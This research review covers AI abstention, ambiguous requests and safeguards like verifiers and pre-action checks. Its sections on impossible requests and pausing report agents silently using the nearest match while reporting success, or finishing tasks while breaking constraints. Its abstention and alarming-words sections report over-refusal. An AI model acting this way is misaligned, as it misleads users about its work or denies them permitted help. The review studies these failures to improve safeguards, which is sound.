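*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with four options, random guessing earns an average of 0.25 points and abstaining earns 0. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several leading tests that are scored this way. It adds that the people whose preferences developers use to train models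 often prefer confident answers to uncertain ones. Guo and colleagues attribute the CLEAR results to training on such preferences.

A different scoring rule would remove the incentive. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use one that gives nothing for abstaining and sets the other scores by a confidence threshold τ (tau):

score for a right answer = 1 − τ

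score for a wrong answer = −τ

If the model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p − τ on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than τ. With τ at 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so a blind guess among four options loses 0.60 on average.

The incentive to guess could explain why GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" more often than "I don't know". On an ordinary exam, "None of the above" is sometimes the right answer and earns a point, while "I don't know" never does. Guo and colleagues suggest instead that models abstain less when the wording gives them less authority. They did not test either explanation.

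Models might also choose wrong answers because they treat every list of options as complete. They may have learned this from exams, which nearly always include the right answer. Such a model behaves like a Bayesian reasoner with no residual category for unlisted answers. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but it would do little to correct this assumption. The model would need to learn that the list may be incomplete.

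Kim and Jung's experiment partly separates these explanations. They told models that a wrong answer would lose them 0.5, 1 or 2 points, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. Telling models to abstain when no listed option was valid helped much more. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash could solve, its rate of choosing a wrong option fell from 31% to 9%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 24% to 13%. This suggests that assuming the list is complete causes more of these errors than deliberate gambling does, though every model still made some.

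Kalai and colleagues could reply that a penalty mentioned in a prompt is a poor test of what a model learned in training. A model that has learned to answer whenever it can may ignore the stated score. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found similar behavior in 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than 1 point, although the models should have abstained more. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, the models largely ignored the threshold.

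Larger models respond somewhat better. Moon describes a later study by Kalai's group in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied only the stated penalty, and according to Moon, abstention barely changed.

Models can also be too cautious. According to Moon's summary, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicted abstention, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The model seems to have had a usable signal of its own uncertainty but applied the wrong cut-off to it.

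A stronger test of the scoring explanation is to change the rewards during training. Terven and colleagues did this by training Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the score each one receives. Their score penalised errors, but the versions they compared showed no consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer scored a model this way throughout its training.

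A separate selector, which leaves the model unchanged and releases or withholds each of its answers, was more successful. On a set of trivia questions, the selector released answers to 31% of questions, compared with 20% for a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence. The share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 15%. On a second set of questions, however, releasing no answers would have scored better than using the selector.

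Scoring that rewards guessing is a weaker explanation for the OncoRounds results, because requesting available data did not lower a model's score and could have helped it reach the right diagnosis. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from complete case descriptions, in which someone else has already gathered the evidence. If so, developers would have to do more than penalise wrong answers on exams. They would also have to train models on cases where a good result depends on noticing missing information and asking for it.

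## Do AI assistants notice when a request fits none of their readings?

Researchers can delete the right answer from a multiple-choice exam question and see what a model does, but a request comes with no list of readings, so the assistant has to think of them itself. It can go wrong when several readings fit, when the user asks for something that doesn't exist, or when nobody has asked it for anything. An assistant may handle one of these situations well and another badly, so the evidence on each should be considered separately.

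### When several readings fit

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested how models handle queries with more than one valid answer. For example, a manager may ask about the performance of senior employees without saying whether "senior" means age, rank or years in the company. The researchers gave a simulated user a few hidden preferences, just enough to single out one answer. If the model asked about a preference, the user revealed it. If the model answered based on a wrong assumption, the user replied with the preferences it had missed. The user answered any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment."

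The researchers measured dissatisfaction by counting faults that would probably annoy a real user. These were wrong assumptions that the user had to correct, questions the model had already asked or the user had already answered, and questions about things that didn't matter to the user. Irrelevant questions counted for less early in a conversation, when the model still had little information. If a query had two readings and one open preference, an irrelevant question counted as half a fault until the user revealed the preference, and as a full fault afterwards.

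The table shows the share of conversations without any of these faults. The last row gives the rate, calculated from the number of readings in each set, for a model that always answers immediately with one valid reading.

| Model | General questions | Database queries | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 21.5% | 34.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 23.4% | 36.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.5% | 37.6% | 19.2% |
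| GPT-5.4 | 31.8% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Always guessing a valid reading | 31.3% | 42.4% | 33.2% |

The researchers didn't tell the models that the queries were ambiguous, and the models usually answered straight away. The general questions had 3.2 readings on average, and the benchmark included a simulated user for each reading. A model that never asks which reading is meant can satisfy only one of those users, so guessing succeeds about 31% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did no better.

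The wording was the same for every simulated user, so it offered no clue to which one was asking. This weakens Dutta and colleagues' suggestion that the models with higher rates are better at inferring what the user intends. On charts, all four models fell well below the guessing rate. Many of their first charts presumably matched none of the valid readings, perhaps because chart requests left more details open.

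Telling a model to ask more questions removed one fault but created others. The next table shows how GPT-5.4 handled general questions under different instructions. All figures except those in the last column are averages per conversation.

| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | No faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 31.8% |
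| Ask if the query is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.2 | 24.6% |
| Refined instructions | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 39.5% |

To write the refined instructions, the researchers had an AI coding tool look for recurring mistakes in 600 of GPT-5.4's conversations. One mistake was assuming the best-known meaning, such as the American version of something when the user meant the British one. Another was asking for confirmation after the model had already understood. The refined instructions gave the best results on all three sets, but the 600 conversations came from those same sets, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere.

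OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.4, fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. This is close to the decision theorists' rule for when to ask. But a model can follow it only if it detects that the outcome is in doubt. An assistant that has generated five reasons to delete the invoices detects no doubt about deleting them.

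A wrong assumption does more damage if the model can't abandon it. Laban and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models which take a wrong turn early in a conversation do not recover. Hu and colleagues attribute this failure to poor self-assessment. They add that models give too much weight to the first and latest messages and lose track of those in between.

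The simulated users in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* made it easy to recover from wrong assumptions, because they objected to every one and named the preference the model had missed. Conversations without instructions about ambiguity lasted only about two turns. Real users may not notice that a plausible answer rests on a wrong assumption. In the invoice example, the user might find out only when the auditors ask for the files.

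Even a perfect score on this test would not show that a model can tell when all its readings are wrong, because each simulated user wants one of the valid readings. The scoring may also discourage the question that would be most useful when every reading is wrong. If a model asked, "Or did you have something else in mind?", the question would probably count as irrelevant because it targets no particular preference, and the simulated user would tell the model to use its judgment.

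### When the thing requested does not exist

*MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants for smart homes, where a request can refer to something that isn't there. Each assistant received a written description of the house, its devices and their settings, then heard a spoken request. It had to write any command the request called for and a reply to the user. A separate model sorted the replies into six types, such as confirming an action, asking for clarification or reporting that something could not be found.

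Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 10.6% of the requests that called for a clarifying question. But it and the two smaller Gemini 2.5 models each failed on more than 70% of the requests where they should have said that the thing requested could not be found. According to Chen and colleagues, the models often tried to carry out these requests anyway.

An assistant needs one comparison to notice that a request is ambiguous and a different one to notice that none of its readings fit. Suppose a house has two bedroom lamps and the user says, "Turn on the bedroom lamp." Both lamps fit equally well, so each gets a probability of 50%, and the assistant can see from the tie that it should ask. Now suppose the user asks for the patio heater in a house that doesn't have one. The closest matches are a patio floodlight and a bedroom thermostat, with invented likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.002. Normalising these to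 sum to 1 gives the floodlight a probability of 91%, so the assistant turns it on.

An assistant that measures its uncertainty to decide when to ask would make this mistake. In one method that Dutta and colleagues tried with GPT-5.4, the assistant asks a question when the entropy of the readings exceeds 0.5. In this example the entropy is 0.69 for the lamps and 0.30 for the heater, so the assistant would ask which lamp the user meant but switch on the floodlight without asking. To catch the error, it would have to compare the floodlight with the request and notice that a floodlight gives off hardly any heat.

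The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are weak evidence for this explanation. The model's instructions for ambiguous commands were emphatic: "you MUST ask for clarification. Never guess." The only instruction to report something missing concerned routines, which are saved sets of actions such as turning on the patio light at 7 a.m. on weekends. Part of the contrast may therefore reflect how well the model followed instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed to confirm 73.0% of the valid requests it should have carried out. If it asked needless questions in many of those cases, its low miss rate on ambiguous requests would partly reflect a general tendency to ask questions.

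Chen and colleagues describe the failures as requests for absent devices, but the grading model was told to look for "a specified routine" that the assistant could not find, so the test may mostly involve missing routines. The grading model might also count a sensible reply such as "I can't find a bedtime routine. Did you mean the evening one?" as a clarifying question, and so as an error.

AI customer service agents face a similar problem when users ask for something the company doesn't offer. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing test with simulated airline and retail customers so that each conversation began with a faulty request. Some requests were ambiguous. Others asked for an action, an option or an area of service that the system didn't support, and the agent was supposed to hand these over to a human. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5, both now old models,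 succeeded with only about 20% of the unsupported requests.

The agents succeeded with almost none of the ambiguous requests, but that doesn't mean they found ambiguity harder to notice. To succeed, they had to meet the user's goal and also file an internal report about the ambiguity. The researchers had just introduced the reporting step, whereas the agents' standing instructions already mentioned handing customers over to a human.

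The researchers then had another model check each conversation against a list of known kinds of faulty request. When it found one, it inserted a recovery plan into the agent's reasoning. In this role, Sonnet 3.7 flagged nearly all the faulty requests, and the agents' success rate rose substantially. The plans also helped with contradictory requests and unsupported areas of service, two kinds of fault that the researchers had left off the list.

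This suggests that the agents failed partly because they weren't looking for a problem, since Sonnet 3.7 could recognise one when that was its only task. But every request it checked in the main experiment was faulty, so the near-perfect detection rate doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm. It also had a list of faults to look for, whereas an assistant handling an unusual request may have no description of what has gone wrong.

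An agent could also notice a problem and not report it, and the result for the user may be the same as if it had noticed nothing. Suppose the invoice assistant correctly understands that it should move the files to the auditors' folder, but the folder doesn't exist. If it puts them in the nearest match and reports that the job is done, the user believes the auditors have the invoices. To find out whether it overlooked the problem or concealed it, researchers would have to check whether it searched for the folder and what the search returned. A prompt to look for what doesn't fit would help an assistant that never searched, but one that searched and found nothing needs to tell the user that the folder is missing.

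### When nobody has asked for anything

A voice assistant picks up speech that isn't meant for it, so it should always include "this is not a request to me" among its candidate readings. *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this. Its benchmark has 2,078 scenes, 1,801 computer-generated and 277 recorded with actors. In some scenes a user wants something from the assistant, while in others the speech only resembles a request because, for instance, it comes from a television or one person is asking another for help.

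The table shows how often some of the 14 models wrongly detected a request. The last column gives the share of important details they recovered from genuine requests in audio-only scenes.

| Model | False detections, audio only | False detections, with video | Details recovered, audio only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.0% | 27.5% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 40.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 55.3% | 73.8% | 71.5% |
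| GPT-Realtime-2 | 63.4% | – | 63.4% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 80.7% | 82.2% | 78.0% |

With audio only, 11 of the 14 models wrongly detected a request in more than half of the scenes without one. Seed 2.0 Lite was the best at understanding genuine requests but among the worst at recognising when there was none. Interpreting a request is evidently a different skill from judging whether there is one, much as ranking the possible readings of a request differs from rejecting them all.

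These rates would be misleading estimates for an ordinary household. The researchers made the scenes without a request deliberately hard by discarding scripts in which the words alone made it obvious that nobody was addressing the assistant. They also asked the models to analyse a recording, and a model that reports a request in an analysis might not act on it in someone's home. However, the errors don't seem to be limited to computer-generated scenes. In a comparison of Chinese video scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro made false detections in 35% of the acted scenes and 41% of the generated ones. The other four models did worse on the acted scenes, three of them slightly and one markedly.

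The errors suggest that models rely too heavily on wording. Questions, commands and complaints produced the most false detections, about 11.5 percentage points above each model's average. Models had the most trouble recognizing that a scene contained no request when the speech came from a broadcast or someone in the background, or when the speaker was talking to another person. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most reliable model overall, was 26 points worse than its average when the speech came from the wrong source. For example, when a television character says "Turn off the lights", the command is clear, and only its source shows that it isn't meant for the assistant.

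Models also made the opposite mistake. When users expressed a need indirectly, models recovered 7 to 8 points fewer of the important details than their average. On genuine requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 82.9% of the details in the spoken words but only 44.7% of those it had to infer from visuals, other sounds or earlier conversation. Unexplained findings often lie in this sort of context, so an assistant that pays attention mainly to the words can miss evidence against its preferred reading even when that evidence is readily available.

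Chen and colleagues also tested whether better understanding leads to better replies. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer each scene twice, once with the correct interpretation supplied and once without. The interpretation included a note when there was no request. People who compared the replies blind had no preference in 40.0% of cases. Otherwise, they chose the reply based on the correct interpretation 85.8% of the time. Gemini could evidently respond well to many of these scenes when given the correct interpretation.

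### When alarming words suggest harm

Wording can also lead an assistant to see a harmful aim in an innocent request. Hu and colleagues describe refusal as depending on a usually implicit estimate of the probability that answering would cause harm. Over-refusal occurs when this estimate is too high for a harmless request, and they attribute it largely to verbal shortcuts. A model may react to a word such as "kill" whatever the context, for example when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process. The word "process" doesn't fit a violent reading of that request.

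The invoice request contains both an alarming phrase and a detail that suggests a harmless purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds are 1 to 99 that a user who asks an assistant to clear invoices out of a shared folder wants to hide them rather than move them. If people who are hiding records are 20 times as likely to add "before the auditors arrive", the odds rise to 20 to 99, or a probability of 17%. The remark about the index should bring the probability back down to 1%, because with the earlier figures, users who want to move the invoices are 20 times as likely to make it as users who are hiding records.

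An assistant that reacts only to the auditors keeps its suspicion at 17%, which may be enough for it to refuse. Paying attention to the index will not help if the assistant hasn't considered a move. Suppose the only innocent reading on its list, with the same starting odds, is that the user wants to delete clutter. That user is as unlikely to make the remark as someone hiding records, so the suspicion stays at 17%. An incomplete list can thus make an honest person look guilty, because it omits the innocent explanation that fits the evidence.

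Hu and colleagues warn against simply making models refuse only when they are more suspicious, because that would also let through requests from people who mean harm. They want models to judge risk more accurately from the request, its context and the user. The same answer may be safe for most people but dangerous for someone vulnerable, and current models account for this poorly. In studies they cite, users found blunt refusals very frustrating and strongly preferred a partial answer.

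Their paper interprets over-refusal but reports no new measurements of it. A refusal rate on harmless requests can show that a model refuses too readily, but not whether it ignored details that pointed to a harmless purpose. To find out, researchers could test each harmless request in three versions: a plain one, one with an alarming phrase, and one with the same phrase plus a detail that is hard to reconcile with a harmful aim. If refusals rise with the phrase and don't fall again with the detail, the model is giving alarming words more weight than the evidence against them. The omni-demand results make this plausible, because clear wording also outweighed signs that the obvious reading was wrong in those tests. But recognising a request and judging its purpose are different tasks, so the errors may have different causes.

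### The measurement that is still missing

None of these studies measured how often an assistant notices that all its readings are wrong when the user wants something real and possible. The invoice example is such a case, because the auditors' folder exists, the assistant can move files, and the user has made a request. The simulated users with hidden preferences always wanted one of the valid readings. The smart-home and customer service tests covered requests for things the system didn't have or couldn't do, and the omni-demand benchmark covered speech that wasn't addressed to the assistant.

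Testing this requires knowing which readings the model considers, and those differ from one model to another. Researchers could write requests with a known purpose, have the model interpret each one 50 times without acting, and select the requests for which the right reading never appeared. This could select some requests wrongly, since a reading that the model produces 5% of the time would be absent from all 50 attempts about 8% of the time.

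The model would then handle the selected requests as an assistant that can either act or ask a clarifying question. For comparison, it would also handle versions reworded so that its readings include the right one. Hu and colleagues recommend a similar pairing of answerable and underspecified cases for studying premature closure. A model that notices a poor fit should ask more often when the right reading is missing. If it asks equally often in both versions, its questions don't depend on whether its readings fit.

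The researchers would also need to record the model's questions. If it asks "Should I delete these or archive them?", it has noticed a choice between two readings. A question like "Why does the index need to stay up to date?" shows that it has noticed a detail neither reading explains. Finally, they could ask the model what else each request might mean, to separate the readings it had merely overlooked from those outside its hypothesis space.

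## Which clinical safeguards carry over to AI systems

The largest difference between diagnosis and intent inference is that an assistant can ask the user, who knows the answer. An AI safeguard can therefore succeed by leading the assistant to ask a good question, while a clinical safeguard has to lead the doctor to the right diagnosis or test.

Asking doesn't always settle what a user wants. Kim and colleagues note that users of spoken systems often struggle to express or even identify what they want, and some conceal it. A user's intent can also change when they see what the assistant is about to do, whereas a disease doesn't change because a doctor proposes a treatment. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) sorted 61 complicated requests to an online shop by what made them difficult. In 10 of them, the simulated customer revised the request when the agent asked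 for confirmation.

An assistant's inference about what a user wants may never be tested. A second biopsy revealed the brain tumour in Newman-Toker's patient, but if a user accepts the assistant's work without comment, nobody may ever learn that they wanted something else.

A checklist is easier to fit into an AI agent's work than into diagnosis, which has no obvious moment for one. An agent must call a tool to delete a file, for example, and a program can hold that call until the agent has completed a check. Many of an agent's actions can also be reversed, unlike a dose of cyclophosphamide.

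A model can also easily repeat its reasoning, while a hospital can't have the same doctor diagnose a patient afresh 50 times. But repetition helps only if the errors differ, and Hu and colleagues warn that sampling many answers is ineffective when a model produces narrow variations of the same flawed logic. An assistant that overlooks the auditors' folder may overlook it every time, and its consistent answers would then look like good evidence.

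### Systems with a built-in challenger

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) assigns the job of doubting the leading diagnosis to a separate role. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diseases, and Dr. Test-Chooser picks the tests that best separate them. Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. Dr. Stewardship opposes expensive tests of little value, and Dr. Checklist looks for inconsistencies. The panel then decides whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

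The models worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and received findings only on request. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, diagnosed 78.6% of them correctly on its own, with tests costing $7,850 per case. When it played the panel, it diagnosed 81.9% correctly at $4,735 per case. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant for o3, but it was for all but one of the other models. Combining several panels raised accuracy to 85.5%, so repetition did help here.

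In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity and ordered a brain scan. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, because Dr. Hypothesis had suggested a poison available in the hospital. Nori and colleagues credit both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with such successes, but they base this on selected cases rather than on running the panel without Dr. Challenger. None of the patients was healthy, so the test also can't show whether a challenger leads to needless investigation of ordinary complaints.

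Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, removed steps one at a time from SIA, their system for troubleshooting technical faults, such as a water pump that sometimes fails to start. One part of SIA questions the user and proposes a cause. A separate part keeps a list of possible causes, including an "other cause" entry that can't be the final answer. Before this part considers each of the user's first answers, SIA names an observation that would count against the leading cause. SIA can also add a cause to the list if an answer supports it. If the two parts produce different explanations, SIA asks the user a question that should help distinguish between them.

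The researchers tested SIA on 100 solved cases from online forums, with a model playing the user. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely SIA's chosen cause matched the reported solution and how closely the best match on its list did, whether or not SIA chose it.

| Version of SIA | Chosen cause | Best cause on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.2 | 89.2 |
| Without challenges to the leading cause | 74.0 | 85.5 |
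| Without adding new causes | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Without follow-up questions | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Without the separate list of causes | 72.8 | 84.7 |

Adding causes helped most in getting a good answer onto the list, while challenging the leading cause helped more in getting a good answer chosen. This fits the distinction between never considering the right candidate and stopping too soon. The results are only suggestive, because Marozzo and Liò give no confidence intervals for the differences, and the same model ran SIA, simulated the user and scored the answers. SIA also asked more questions per case, 5.2 compared with 3.7 for a simpler method that scored 72.8.

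SIA treats the user's theory of the fault as a guess to be checked, which is sensible because the user may be wrong about a pump. The same approach would be a mistake in an assistant that infers intent, because when a user says where the invoices should go, that is normally the best evidence of what they want.

### Asking what doesn't fit

Checking a request phrase by phrase for details that don't fit the inferred intent works only if the assistant can judge what a user with each possible intent would have written.

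Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, tested a similar skill in seven language models, using simulated 20-gene networks, each with one hidden fault. The models could alter genes and observe the effects before naming the fault. On networks where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One model ran three experiments that contradicted its favoured explanation, ran 14 more and still chose that explanation.

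To find out why, the researchers gave the models complete records of earlier experiments and two possible faults. When the models were also told what result each fault would produce in each experiment, they answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to predict those results themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could find the decisive result in a long record, but they struggled to work out what results each fault would produce.

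An assistant should therefore write down what each interpretation of a request predicts before it looks for a mismatch. Everyday requests may be easier than invented genes, since models are trained on a lot of text about tasks like tidying folders. Assistants are also likely to raise false alarms. When two faults predicted nearly the same result, the models recognised that the result was uninformative only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually chose whichever prediction was numerically closer.

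An assistant can also explain away a mismatch. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that considered a correct way to meet a requirement, then chose an incorrect one because it assumed a preference the task didn't state. The invoice assistant could dismiss the remark about the index in the same way. This would be easier to spot if the assistant marked which premises came from the user and which it had added.

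### Pausing before an irreversible action

The counterpart of a diagnostic time-out is a check that software imposes just before an agent does something it can't easily undo. Agents probably shouldn't decide for themselves when to pause. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on vague instructions for managing computer systems, and reports that cues about how much damage could result only weakly affected what the agents did.

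Chen, Liu and Yu built such a check for customer service. If a language model classifies a request as complicated, the agent has to review every change to the company's records before making it. The agent checks whether the change would block something else the customer wants, whether the details are exact, and whether the change follows earlier conditions such as "do not cancel the whole order".

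The table shows how many requests to the online shop each agent handled successfully in at least three of four attempts, before and after the researchers added the new procedure. The figures for routine requests are the totals minus the complicated requests.

| Agent (simulated customer) | Complicated requests, out of 61 | Routine requests, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
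| ChatGPT 5.5 (Gemini 2.5) | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 (Gemini 3.5) | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

All three agents improved on complicated requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that routine requests dilute this benefit in the overall results, but dilution can't explain why ChatGPT 5.5 handled 12 fewer routine requests than before. Similarly, the Japanese students did worse on easy cases after reading a content checklist. The procedure also includes a prompt to clarify conflicts and several automatic corrections, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the pause.

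Blocking an AI agent's bad action doesn't ensure that the agent will then complete the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a second step that checked each action of two small open models against company policy. This step caught up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. But after a block, the agents completed the task in at most 21% of cases, and in almost none of the harder retail ones. Checking also multiplied the amount of text the models had to process by 2.0 to 2.8, depending on the setting. Stronger models probably recover more often, but a failed check should still lead to a definite next step, such as asking the user a question.

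The check also has to test whether an action matches what the user wanted. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a check that blocks actions that can't be carried out as written, such as an edit to a passage that has since changed. It doesn't test for intent, so a correctly written command to delete the March invoices would pass even if the user wanted to keep them.

Only the user can supply that judgment, just as the Child Health Patient Safety Organization lists the patient and family among the members of a time-out team. But a user who wants the invoices moved would say yes to "Shall I clear the invoices?" *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a general confirmation such as "shall I proceed?" may be too compressed, and recommends showing the exact order, price and restrictions before a purchase. Similarly, the assistant should name the invoice files and say that it will delete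 them.

### Retrieving likely intents

A content checklist helped the Berlin students when it included the right disease. An assistant can similarly look up intents from earlier work, such as "before an audit, move the records to the auditors' folder".

*LiveAsset* (2026) describes a system that learns intents when users correct an agent, then retrieves those that suit a new situation. In one example, it has learned that personal claims in a product review should match the user's own experience, so it flags a draft that says "I save 10 min". If the agent's work does not meet a retrieved intent, the system explains what is missing and has the agent revise its answer.

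The system checks the work after the agent's tools have taken effect but before the user sees the reply. It can still correct a product review then, but it can't prevent a file from being deleted, so the invoice assistant would have to retrieve intents before it acts.

Retrieval can surface an interpretation the model overlooked, if someone has recorded it. But a recorded interpretation may mislead the assistant if the company has since changed its procedure, and an incomplete list can raise confidence without improving accuracy, as in the Berlin trial. The list of retrieved intents should therefore include a "something else" entry, and the assistant should still check each intent against the details of the request.

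### Getting a second opinion

A second model can review an interpretation of the user's intent in seconds, but it may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, especially if both are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

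Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

rate of shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 30% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 9%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 16.6%. Replacing the checker with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the share accepted by both to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker that accepts only 15% of false claims lowers that share to 10.4%.

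The researchers' measurements support this. They used simple classifiers to read the judgments of 15 open models from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer should therefore choose a checker mainly for its accuracy.

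A second model may be more useful for proposing readings than for approving them. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, although some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. The second model should see the request without the first model's reading, so that the first reading doesn't influence the second. If the two disagree, the assistant has a reason to ask the user. A colleague who knows about the audit could add information that neither model has.

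### Stating assumptions and following up

A stated assumption, such as "I've taken this to mean that you no longer need these files," is the counterpart of Newman-Toker's certainty ratings. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response from asking a question and from failing to notice that anything is unclear. Stating the assumption saves the user from having to reply when it is right. If the assistant hands the task to another agent, it should pass on the assumption too, or that agent may treat a guess as fact, as happened with the vasculitis.

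A stated assumption protects users only if they read it and object when it is wrong. Real users may not, and letting a wrong inference stand is one of the user behaviours that *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) uses to test agents. A stated assumption is therefore a poor substitute for a question when the action is irreversible.

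Follow-up has a similar weakness, because an action can work as planned and still be wrong. In *As Expected?* (2026), an agent predicts the effect of an action, compares the prediction with what happens and stops if they differ. This can catch a failed deletion, but not a successful deletion of invoices the user wanted to keep.

Gogleva and colleagues also found that a model can fix a problem without identifying its cause. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 of their medium-difficulty gene networks to health but identified the fault in only 55% of them. Changing a different gene can compensate for the fault, much as steroids relieved the symptoms of the brain tumour.

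An assistant may also report that a task is done without disclosing that it broke a rule. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents' task completion was only 2.1 percentage points lower when their instructions left a constraint missing or ambiguous than when they had full instructions, but their compliance with the constraints was 73 points lower. To be useful as follow-up, a report has to include what the assistant did, what it assumed and how to undo its actions, and arrive while they can still be undone.

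### Which safeguards have been tested

The table shows how well the evidence supports applying each safeguard to AI systems. "Tested" means that researchers have tried the AI version, though rarely on requests the assistant had misinterpreted.

| Clinical safeguard | AI counterpart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging the leading diagnosis | A separate step that seeks contrary evidence | Tested in technical troubleshooting, with a modest benefit |
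| "What doesn't fit?" | A list of unexplained details in the request | Plausible; models may need help working out what each reading predicts |
| Diagnostic time-out | A forced check before irreversible actions | Tested; helps with complicated requests but may harm routine ones |
| Content checklist | Retrieved intents | Plausible if the list contains the right intent; the Berlin trial is a warning about incomplete lists |
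| Second opinion | Another model | Tested on factual questions; shared errors limit the benefit |
| Second opinion | The user or a colleague | Plausible, and the best source of missing local facts |
| Provisional label | A stated assumption | Plausible if the user reads it |
| Follow-up | A reversible action and a report | Tested for failed actions; only plausible for wrong readings |
| General checklist | A reminder to reconsider every request | The clinical record counts against relying on it |

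Instructions to abstain reduced models' wrong answers when researchers removed the right option from exam questions, which qualifies the conclusion about general reminders. But those instructions specified what models should do if no answer was good enough, so they were more specific than "What else could it be?", which has shown little benefit in clinical trials.

### The invoice request, step by step

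An assistant can combine the better-supported safeguards into one procedure. Suppose the shared folder holds 42 March invoices, and the assistant is again asked to clear them out before the auditors arrive but keep the index up to date.

1. The assistant lists its readings and what each predicts. Its output is "delete clutter: the user doesn't need a record of the files", "hide records: the user wants no trace of the files" and "something else". This step can fail if the assistant leaves out the last entry or fills the list with different reasons for deletion.
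2. It compares each phrase with these predictions. The output is one unexplained detail, the remark about the index. The assistant could still explain it away by assuming that the user wants deleted files removed from the index.
3. It looks for inexpensive evidence. The index turns out to have a column for each file's current location, and a retrieved note says that the company moved its payroll records for an earlier inspection. The output is a new reading, that the user wants the invoices moved. If the company had no such note, or the note described an old procedure, this step could produce nothing or a wrong destination.
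4. The software holds any deletion while the assistant asks, "What should happen to the March invoices?" The user replies that they should go to the auditors' folder. A hurried user might just repeat "clear them out", and a dishonest one might lie.
5. The assistant states the exact effect: "I'll move 42 files to the auditors' folder and update their locations in the index. I won't delete anything." The user now notices that three of the files are drafts and asks to keep them back, so the plan changes to 39 files. A user who approves without reading would miss this. If the auditors' folder didn't exist, the assistant should say so and stop. *Never the Number* (2026) likewise recommends that a system refuse an unsupported request rather than improvise a similar action.
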